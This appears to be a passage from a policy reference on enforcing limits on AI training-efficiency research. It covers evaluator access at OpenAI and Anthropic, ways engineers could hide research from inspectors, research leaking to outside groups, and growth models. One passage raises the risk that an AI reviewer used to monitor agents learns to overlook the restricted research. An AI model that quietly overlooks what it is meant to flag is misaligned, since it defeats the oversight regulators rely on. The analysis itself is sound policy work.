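| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, results of reinforcement learning, partly trained models | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
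| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Of the details Anthropic withholds from outside evaluators, model architecture matters most for an efficiency rule, because network design is one of the main subjects of efficiency research. Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it generally tries to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also says it can't make compute and training information public. A public inspector would not work for a competitor at the same time but might join one later, so a licensing law would need long cooling-off periods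 as well as secrecy duties.

Evaluators' access to staff is also limited. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's evaluators without the company's prior approval, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in the same report that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Under a research rule, an engineer who wanted to report the secret optimiser could hardly use a channel that required the evaluators to tell her employer first.

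Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators, but argues that it gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. These limits don't show that inspection is impossible, because an inspector with legal powers would not need the company's consent. The pilots show that developers can let a few outsiders work among their staff, and that they guard the information an efficiency inspector would need most.

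Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he says, get rotating teams of examiners and have processes that examiners have studied for decades, while six people can review only a slice of a frontier developer's work. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about scale is sound, because six people cannot read everything that thousands of researchers and their AI agents write.

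*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes making a small team more useful by having developers make specific safety claims that evaluators try to prove or disprove. A research rule could combine this method with the attestations. For example, the developer would state that nobody had changed the optimiser in any training run that quarter, and inspectors would search for a counterexample. Such a claim is much easier to check than a general promise not to do efficiency research.

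### Small experiments

Many past innovations took no more than about 10²¹ operations to develop. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would perform that many in less than four days, for about $1,700 at $2.50 per chip per hour. A covered developer with 100,000 chips would need less than 0.01% of them for such an experiment. The logs would record the job, but inspectors would have to pick it out from thousands of others.

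An engineer could also use her own money to rent eight chips from a cloud company instead of using the developer's. The regulator could require cloud companies to report rentals by people on its register, but the engineer could ask a friend to rent the chips for her. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

The large test at the end is easier to find because it needs many chips and usually a manager's approval. A rule about which methods the developer uses in large runs is therefore much easier to check than a rule about which ideas its staff explore. A cap on total research operations would be moderately easy to check because the developer's scheduling software already assigns each job to chips, but someone would still have to confirm that the developer had labelled the research jobs correctly.

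### Permitted projects that hide prohibited ones

The engineers can also hide the large test inside the crash project. Some optimiser changes that make a training run less likely to fail may also let the developer make larger adjustments to the weights at each step, so the model learns in fewer steps. If an inspector asked about the new optimiser, the engineers could truthfully say that it made training more stable.

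The engineers' measurements would be better evidence of their purpose than their statements. A team interested only in crashes would compare how often runs failed. If it also compared model performance after a fixed number of operations, across dozens of optimiser settings, it was probably looking for efficiency. The regulator could require the developer to register in advance what each large experiment would measure, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. This would not stop a careful team, because training software routinely records a model's performance and the engineers could analyse those records later without running new experiments.

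Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard from the American pause on virus research, the engineers' stated purpose would not matter, but the standard would also cover many honest projects to make training more stable. The regulator would have to either permit these projects and accept some hidden efficiency research, or forbid them and leave the developer with less reliable training.

### More research than people can review

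AI agents make inspection harder because a single developer may have tens of thousands of them at work. Human inspectors could not read everything the agents produced, so they would depend on an AI reviewer to choose which cases they read.

Suppose a developer's staff and agents make 100,000 code changes a week and ten of them involve restricted research. A reviewer that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would send inspectors about 1,000 cases, of which only nine would involve restricted research. If an inspector could resolve ten cases a day, the regulator would need about 20 inspectors for that developer.

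Inspecting five developers would cost a modest sum, about $60 million a year. The regulator would need 100 inspectors in total to deal with flagged code, and perhaps 50 more as resident auditors and interviewers. Recruiting people with the right skills may take $400,000 a year each. Five developers just over the $1 billion trigger would together spend about $5 billion a year on research, so a licence fee of 1.2% of that spending would pay for the inspectors. If agents produced five times as many code changes and the reviewer did not improve, the regulator would need 100 inspectors at each developer for flagged code alone.

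Agents are easier to inspect than people in one respect, because a developer can save every instruction an agent receives and every command it runs for inspectors to search. No such record exists of an engineer's thinking. Scher also expects fewer legal and moral objections to constant monitoring of AI systems than of employees. The four engineers would therefore be more likely to be caught if they asked an agent to design the optimiser than if they worked it out at a whiteboard. However, the regulator would be using one AI system to judge the work of others, and would have to make sure that system had not learned to overlook the research it was supposed to find.

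## How much efficiency research happens outside covered developers

Inspectors can find out whether licensed companies obey the rule, but everyone else can keep doing efficiency research. Leakage is the efficiency progress that continues outside the rule. Some of it comes from staff and projects that move because of the rule. The rest comes from universities, chipmakers, startups, hobbyists and foreign companies that were already doing this research, and their record shows how much the rule would miss even if nobody moved.

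### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of past innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The paper also helps to show who made these innovations. Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. He added three earlier models that they build on and listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used.

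For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the chips. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, and FlashAttention took about 6 × 10²⁰. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations. Many of these do the same mathematics in a different way, so a short test can show that they work, but the test may need many chips at once. ZeRO, a Microsoft method that divides a model's memory needs among many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

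None of the reported experiments would be expensive for a company to repeat today. The most expensive was Meta's work on multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words ahead. It took 3.9 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $670,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour if H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed. A well-funded startup could afford that, but most university laboratories could not. The figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, which papers rarely report.

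The compute used to develop these innovations is growing, however. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, Barnett found that the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold each year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Small groups might then fall behind, although researchers with fewer chips could probably manage with smaller experiments than those published.

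The list probably understates the work of covered developers. Meta and DeepSeek could only adopt methods they knew about, so anything that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic kept secret is missing. Barnett also counted only the first paper on each innovation, although somebody usually has to confirm that it works in much larger models, and large companies are in the best position to do that. He left out post-training too, so the list doesn't show who improves the later stages of training.

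### Who made them

Barnett's appendix gives the sector and country of each innovation but not the organisation, so the count by organisation below is this reference's own. It assigns each innovation to the organisation most closely associated with its paper and keeps Barnett's division between academic and industrial teams.

| Organisation | Innovations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | 19% | Transformer, Chinchilla scaling laws |
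| Meta | 6 | 17% | Multi-token prediction |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3% | Training a model to fill in missing text |
| Microsoft | 3 | 8% | ZeRO |
| Chipmakers: Nvidia (3) and Graphcore (1) | 4 | 11% | Splitting a model's layers across chips |
| Universities | 7 | 19% | FlashAttention, the AdamW optimiser |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 14% | Multi-head latent attention |
| Other companies: Zhuiyi, ServiceNow and Sea | 3 | 8% | Rotary position embedding |

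A rule that covered only Google, Meta and OpenAI would have reached 14 of the 36 innovations, or 39%. Microsoft also trains large models and would probably be covered, which brings the total to 17, or 47%. Slightly more than half of the innovations therefore came from groups that a rule for American frontier developers would not cover. Adding Nvidia would raise the covered share to 56%, and adding DeepSeek instead would raise it to 61%.

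These shares assume that the same companies were covered throughout. But in 2017, when Google published the Transformer, it would not have met a trigger of 10²⁶ training operations, and OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, which probably exaggerates the Chinese share. Four of the innovations in Llama 3 came from Meta. Without these nine, American frontier developers made 13 of the remaining 27 innovations, or 48%. The result barely changes, but both samples are small, and a list based on two other models might give a different answer.

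Universities and companies develop some innovations together. Tim Dettmers was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when he worked with Meta researchers and others on LLM.int8(), a way of storing a model in less precise numbers. ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the training work from AI chips to ordinary processors, came from the University of California, Merced, and Microsoft. Barnett counts both as industrial. If the rule covered joint projects, Microsoft and Meta would have had to withdraw, but the university researchers could have continued with other funding.

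Universities' share of the innovations in this sample has fallen, from four of the ten that date from before 2020 to three of the 26 since. Six of the seven academic innovations took less than 10²¹ operations, though one of the six, a method for spreading very long texts across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 400 H100s. The seventh, a 2024 study of better training data, took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. If larger experiments keep becoming more common, universities may contribute fewer new methods unless they can borrow chips, and the companies most able to lend chips are often the ones the rule would cover.

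### Counting gains instead of papers

A count of innovations treats a tool for splitting text into pieces as equal to the Transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each major innovation contributed. They removed features one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

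The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. A series of small improvements from outside groups would therefore probably weaken a ceiling more slowly than multiplying their gains suggests.

Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, the gains are much larger near the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to about 10²² operations, roughly the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published by DeepMind in 2022, accounted for another 3.7-fold gain by showing how to balance model size against the amount of training data. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed only a 2.6-fold gain.

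These three gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total. Both came from what is now one company, Google. By this measure, a rule that covered under half of the innovations would have covered most of the progress.

The reconstruction has important weaknesses. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), so the biggest gains are extrapolated far beyond the experimental results. The total is also well below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Part of the difference may come from better training data, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also included no innovations after 2023, so they leave out the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since.

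Inventing the Transformer also probably did not require a large company. Its published experiments used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a university could have afforded. Attention, its central operation, came from academic work on machine translation in 2014. The largest benefits came later, when companies trained much bigger models with the design.

Other groups could therefore discover the next such design, but they might not recognise its value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, or even worse than the method it replaces, so they expect limits on compute to slow discovery.

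Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, draw a similar distinction between compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit in large models. They estimated gains for seven innovations from published results and tested five of them in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain of 1 means no change, and a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The last column, which shows where each innovation came from, is again this reference's own.

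| Innovation | Type | Gain from published results | Gain in tests, smaller and larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | Not tested | Google |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Google |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52×, 0.96× | OpenAI |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1×, but faster for users | 0.67×, 0.93× | Google |
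| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87×, 1.35× | Zhuiyi |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84×, 1.42× | University of Toronto |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1×, but 2–4× faster | 1.06×, 1.00× | Stanford University |

All three compute-independent innovations came from groups that an American rule for frontier developers would not cover, while all four compute-dependent ones came from Google or OpenAI. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a general pattern, but they are consistent with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, in which outsiders contributed many modest improvements and one large company contributed the biggest.

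The tests give weaker support for calling the first group "independent" of scale. Combining layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped each run after 50,000 steps, although the larger model needs about 600,000 to finish training, so the gain over a complete run could differ.

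The two studies disagree about how much efficiency comes from mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network process each word. Sanderson and colleagues credit it with a 7- to 11-fold gain, though the upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues take a twofold gain from the literature and assume that it doesn't grow with scale. Chinese developers rely heavily on the design, so their contribution looks larger under Sanderson and colleagues' estimate.

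How much the outside work matters depends on which risks the law targets. If regulators mainly fear models trained just below a high ceiling, the covered developers' large, scale-dependent innovations matter most. If they also fear training on small, unmonitored clusters, methods from universities and startups matter more than their modest measured gains suggest, because they already work on small clusters.

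### A contest that anyone can enter

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and must reach a fixed level of accuracy on text the model has not seen. Each new record comes with its code, so later entrants can build on it. The main version uses a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

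METR (2026) analysed 77 training-speed records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run at that speed costs about 48 cents, so a student can afford hundreds of attempts.

Most of the speed-up came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Invention became more common as the contest caught up with published research. About a third of the records since January 2025 were based on new ideas, compared with one of the first 20.

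Keller Jordan, who has since joined OpenAI, developed the optimiser Muon with collaborators in 2024, while working outside the large AI companies. Muon adjusts whole tables of weights together, so that a few strong directions don't dominate each update. In 2025, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, found that a modified version needed about half as many operations as AdamW, the usual optimiser. Moonshot then used Muon for Kimi K2, a frontier-scale model, and another Chinese developer used it for GLM-4.5.

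Muon is an example of a small group making a discovery that matters at large scale, but Moonshot adapted it and showed that the gain held in larger models. Of these steps, an American actor-based rule would have stopped only Jordan's continued work on Muon at OpenAI.

Much of the speedrun is less relevant to frontier training. METR warns that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with 100 billion, and that the public record shows only the attempts that worked. But the gains are mostly the kind that weakens a ceiling on training operations. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, almost all of the speedrun's algorithmic gains came from using fewer operations, and running the same operations with faster software played a minor role.

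METR classified the records by the depth and origin of the idea, not by the contributor's employer. Some contributors may have worked at companies the rule would cover, so at most 36 outsiders contributed to these records.

### AI agents as research staff

Individuals and small companies can now have AI agents run efficiency experiments. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who no longer worked there, gave an agent two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

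*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a group of agents working on a similar task, with each experiment limited to five minutes on one H100. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, each experiment cost about 21 cents. The agents formed three teams, which worked simultaneously on network design, the optimiser and the training schedule, and found improvements in several unrelated parts of the program.

Prime Intellect, a startup that offers computing for AI research, has run much larger tests on the speedrun's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of minutes and lets entrants change only the optimiser and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two commercial agents made roughly 10,000 runs over about two weeks in May. They used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, worth about $35,000 at the same price. One agent, running Anthropic's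 Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

A later test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 18 models and 153 runs. The agents had no internet access, started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and knew only that a better one existed. By then a human entrant had claimed a result of 2,600 steps. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days on eight H200s. The chip time would cost about $4,200, not counting the price of the model.

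The better models found much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, dropped changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would be used in real model training.

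The best result there was a 1.2-fold gain, a small part of even the lowest published estimate of yearly progress. Agents could still add a lot to leakage if many people used them on larger problems, because a person who can't design an optimiser can pay for an agent to do it. Agents also seem good at combining known methods. If covered developers stopped publishing efficiency research, agents elsewhere would have fewer recent methods to combine, but would still have everything published earlier.

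Cutting outsiders off from covered developers' models would only partly solve this, because an American regulator could not withdraw a model that people already have on their own computers. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download, also got down to 2,930 steps in the later test. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which lasted 85.5 hours. The model wrote a tool for testing changes, ran about 90 screening experiments, and set 19 successive records, each confirmed with eight training runs. It closed about half the gap to the human result, compared with 82% for Fable 5.

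Agents can also do post-training, which Barnett's list leaves out. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents took a small raw model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released and trained it on public data for 104 hours. Its average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of Alibaba's finished version. On a second set of tasks, which the agents had not trained it for, its average rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for Alibaba's version. The work cost about $12,000 in chips and model use. The agents combined known methods, and matching a small existing model is much easier than improving the best one, but the result shows that a small group can now buy competent post-training.

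### What Chinese developers contribute

Foreign developers pose a different problem from students and startups because some regularly publish their methods and have the chips to test them at large scale. Chinese companies made six of Barnett's 36 innovations. Five came from DeepSeek. The sixth, rotary position embedding, came from Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, and encodes the order of words by rotating the numbers that represent them. Both Meta and DeepSeek adopted it.

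The experiments behind DeepSeek's five innovations took between 2.8 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The largest would cost about $300,000 to repeat at the same price and chip speed. These experiments were much bigger than those behind most academic innovations, but small for a company that trains frontier models.

The savings from such methods may be large. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The two models differed in their data and much else, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of any one innovation. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures. Still, anyone can read how DeepSeek trained the model and copy the parts that help.

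Chinese developers have also published their own versions of methods that American companies kept private. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a recipe for a similar model four months later. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the models cost more to run. A rule that stopped OpenAI's research would not have stopped DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek might have started later without OpenAI's example.

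Researchers disagree about how far behind these developers are, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate most of the models in Prime Intellect's later test. On that one task, Kimi K3 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which closed 36% of the gap to the human result. Other Chinese models did much worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, closed 12%.

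A Chinese company with fewer chips could have equally good methods and still produce a weaker model, so a gap in capability may not reflect a gap in efficiency. Even if worse methods explained the whole seven months, the efficiency gap would be modest. The Chinese company would need about 1.9 times as much compute for the same result if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 3.8 times as much if it improves tenfold. If an American rule froze the covered developers' methods and Chinese companies kept improving theirs at the earlier pace, the Chinese methods would catch up in about seven months.

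### States outside an agreement

An international agreement would cover more of this research, but some states might refuse to join. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team conceded that a state outside its proposed treaty could improve its algorithms until a smaller cluster was enough for dangerous training. In the extreme case, these improvements could cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though the team thinks this would take a state with little compute many years.

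The team's answer relies mainly on control of hardware. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders could not produce comparable chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The treaty's ban on assisting prohibited research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or destroying its hardware.

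An American actor-based rule would be much weaker, because it would not cover China. Chinese developers already have enough chips to train strong models, and the rule would not forbid anyone from helping them. The MIRI team thinks that if only the leading country halted development, the second-place country would probably catch up and keep going. The same reasoning applies to a halt in efficiency research, although the United States could use export controls to limit Chinese developers' compute.

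Export controls would probably do less to stop the research itself. Barnett concludes from his study of the 36 innovations that rival states already have enough hardware for the kind of algorithmic research common so far. This is hard to reconcile with his MIRI colleagues' expectation that a non-member would need many years, unless they have a much poorer state than China in mind. Even a poor state could buy eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations on his list, but it would struggle to test which methods still work in large models. This would slow it considerably if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains depend on scale, though it could also wait for a richer country to publish the results.

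If a company in Shenzhen published a method that halved the compute needed for training, every startup and university in the United States could use it the next day, and nobody could undo the publication. The regulator could keep covered developers from using the method in their training runs, but it would have to halve the compute ceiling to restore its original effect on everyone else. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but the failure of research restrictions as only difficult to reverse.

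## How much work would move, and how much progress would slow

Universities, startups and foreign companies would continue their research under an American rule, and some of the covered developers' staff and money would move to them. A simple model that accounts for both can estimate how much longer the rule would keep a compute ceiling effective.

### A model with five numbers

Suppose covered developers supply a share *s* of all effective research input, which means researchers and experiments weighted by how productive they are. The rule removes that share. A fraction *d* of it reappears at uncovered groups, where it is only *q* times as productive as before. The input that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

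*R* = 1 − *s* + *s* × *d* × *q*

If efficiency improved by a factor *g* each year before the rule, afterward it improves by *g* raised to the power *R*^λ. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, halving the research input halves the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, halving the input leaves 71% of the pace, because some of the missing researchers were repeating others' work.

If *g* = 3, *s* = 0.7, *d* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, the remaining input is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.405. The annual factor then falls from 3 to about 1.56 if λ is 1, or to about 2.0 if λ is 0.5. Without the rule, the compute needed for a given model falls tenfold in 2.1 years. With the rule, the same fall takes 5.2 years if λ is 1, or 3.3 years if λ is 0.5.

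These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *s*, *d* or *q*. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Remaining input *R* | Years to fall tenfold, λ = 1 | Years to fall tenfold, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Covered share *s* is 0.4 | 0.66 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Covered share *s* is 0.9 | 0.235 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Nobody moves (*d* = 0) | 0.30 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
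| Twice as much moves (*d* = 0.6) | 0.51 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Moved work is much less productive (*q* = 0.2) | 0.342 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Moved work is just as productive (*q* = 1) | 0.51 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year (*g* = 10) | 0.405 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The rule multiplies the time the ceiling lasts by 1 / *R*^λ, whatever *g* is. At tenfold a year, the ceiling would last only one year without the rule, so a rule that multiplies that time by 2.5 adds just 18 months.

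The covered share matters most, and displacement matters less. In the example, research already outside the rules supplies 0.3 of the remaining 0.405, and displaced work supplies only 0.105. Stopping every departure would add 1.8 years if λ is 1 and about six months if λ is 0.5. Displaced work would outweigh the research already outside only if *d* × *q* exceeded 0.43, for instance if 60% of the covered input moved and kept more than 72% of its productivity.

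### The covered developers' share

Developers don't publish how much computing they use for research, so outsiders can't calculate *s* directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the figures that AI companies could safely release, including research staff by seniority and spending on experiments. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI agents for research. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That estimate covers how OpenAI divided its own computing, but not its share of the world's research.

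Past innovations give a rough range, from 39% by a simple count to about 88% by measured gains. The example's 0.7 falls within this range but has no stronger basis.

Counts of papers miss what academics contribute to the companies' work, while measures of the companies' own staff and compute leave out external research, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe a similar problem in measuring research on chess programs. The count could include only people who work on the best chess engines or everyone who studies game-playing software, and the narrow count usually grows much faster in a young field.

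A share of input also differs from a share of useful results. Covered developers keep many methods secret, so several may have made the same discovery separately. If five companies each spent a fifth of the covered input on the same ten ideas, the field would lose ten ideas, not fifty, if all five were removed. Using a single λ for the whole field misses this duplication because it assumes that every lost researcher is average.

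### How much research is duplicated

The exponent λ comes from a standard equation in growth economics. In the version Erdil and colleagues use, a technology's growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ, where *A* is how advanced the technology already is and *I* is the research input. A positive β means that further improvements get harder to find. Economists call the duplication that λ measures "stepping on toes".

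Published values of λ range widely. The table applies them to the example with *R* = 0.405 and *g* = 3.

| λ | Basis | Annual factor | Years to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average across studies of whole economies | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | Experiments in computer vision | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | Assumption in work on economic growth | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 1 | No duplication | 1.6 | 5.2 |

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) gives the lowest value, an average of about 0.2 across many earlier estimates. There was some sign that journals had favoured certain results. Estimates tended to be higher when the original study measured research by labour, and lower when it covered only rich countries. This is weak evidence about AI, because a national economy's research includes everything from drugs to tractors.

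*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) is closer to the subject. It used 136 experiments to estimate how performance in image classification and object detection depended on computing and on researchers' skills. A 1% increase in computing raised performance by about 0.15% to 0.18%, and a 1% increase in human capital raised it by 0.28% to 0.30%. If both inputs fell together, the combined effect would be a λ of about 0.42 to 0.47. Training efficiency may respond differently from performance on vision tasks.

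*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a penalty of λ = 0.75, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes the same kind of penalty for an individual AI company but requires only that λ be no more than 1.

The data may not settle the value of λ. Erdil and colleagues found that adding a measure of research input often fails to improve the equation's fit, so a statistical test can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the rule had no effect. Poor measures of input are a more likely explanation, but a legislature should not rely on the estimate of 5.2 years, which assumes no duplication.

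### If improvements get harder to find

The simple model leaves out β, which matters more than any of the changes above. The model assumes that progress slows once and then stays at the slower rate. But the past rate of improvement came from a research effort that was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year and that the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If efficiency kept improving only threefold a year while research input also tripled, each further improvement required more research than the last.

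They summarise this with the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. With both tripling every year, the return is about 1. In the growth equation the return equals λ / β, so a return of 1 makes β equal to λ. If the input left by the rule goes on tripling every year from its lower level, the efficiency gain *E* after *t* years follows from

*E*^β = 1 + *R*^λ × (3^(β*t*) − 1)

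If *R* is 1, this gives threefold improvement a year, as it should. With *R* = 0.405, a tenfold gain takes 2.9 years if λ is 1 and 2.7 years if λ is 0.5, so the rule delays that gain by only seven to nine months.

The delay stops growing once the remaining research is back to its old size, which takes about ten months at threefold growth a year. The outside groups then have the same input that the whole field had when the rule began, and they follow the old path ten months late. *R* sets the length of this delay, which stays the same however much longer the rule lasts.

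This result depends on how fast outside research grows after the rule takes effect.

| Growth of the remaining research input | Years to fall tenfold, λ = 1 | Years to fall tenfold, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Doubles each year | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Stops growing | 20 | 6.2 |

Outside research could well triple for a year or two, since neolabs have raised tens of billions of dollars and can hire from the covered developers. It could not stay at that level for long if governments tracked new AI chips and put them in monitored data centres, as Barnett proposes for the compute ceiling. Chip controls would then slow efficiency research more than the rule on covered developers would. But limiting small groups' experiments this way would take away some of the freedom that an actor-based rule is meant to leave them.

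The return of 1 is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that such estimates are probably too high, because they come from a period when compute was growing quickly and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. If the return is lower, the ceiling would erode more slowly with or without the rule. The delay would still depend on how long outside research takes to recover.

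AI systems that help with research could speed up the erosion beyond any of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would start to accelerate without more people or chips if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. If the gain passed 15% and outside groups had access to the models, a small amount of remaining research could speed up without anyone leaving a covered developer.

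### Who would move

The fraction *d* depends on how many researchers would leave and how much money would follow them. A covered developer can keep paying an optimiser specialist who is no longer allowed to work on optimisers, and can move her to safety, products or training models by approved methods. If she would lose shares by resigning, she has another reason to stay. Someone who cares more about the subject than the salary would leave, and in California no non-compete clause would stop her.

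Whether a researcher can leave for a startup depends on investors, who would fund a startup developing cheaper training methods only if somebody could pay for the results. The covered developers are the richest customers, and a rule on transfers would stop them from buying. The startup could still sell to smaller developers, or train its own models below the ceiling, which cheaper methods make more valuable. Some investors would also expect the rule to end. Restricting transfers should therefore reduce *d* somewhat, and giving the rule a known end date should increase it.

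Work also moves without anyone resigning, because a company barred from a project may leave it to a customer or partner. AI agents make this easier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Where agents do the work, an outside group can rent its own and needs to hire only the people who direct them.

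### How productive they would be

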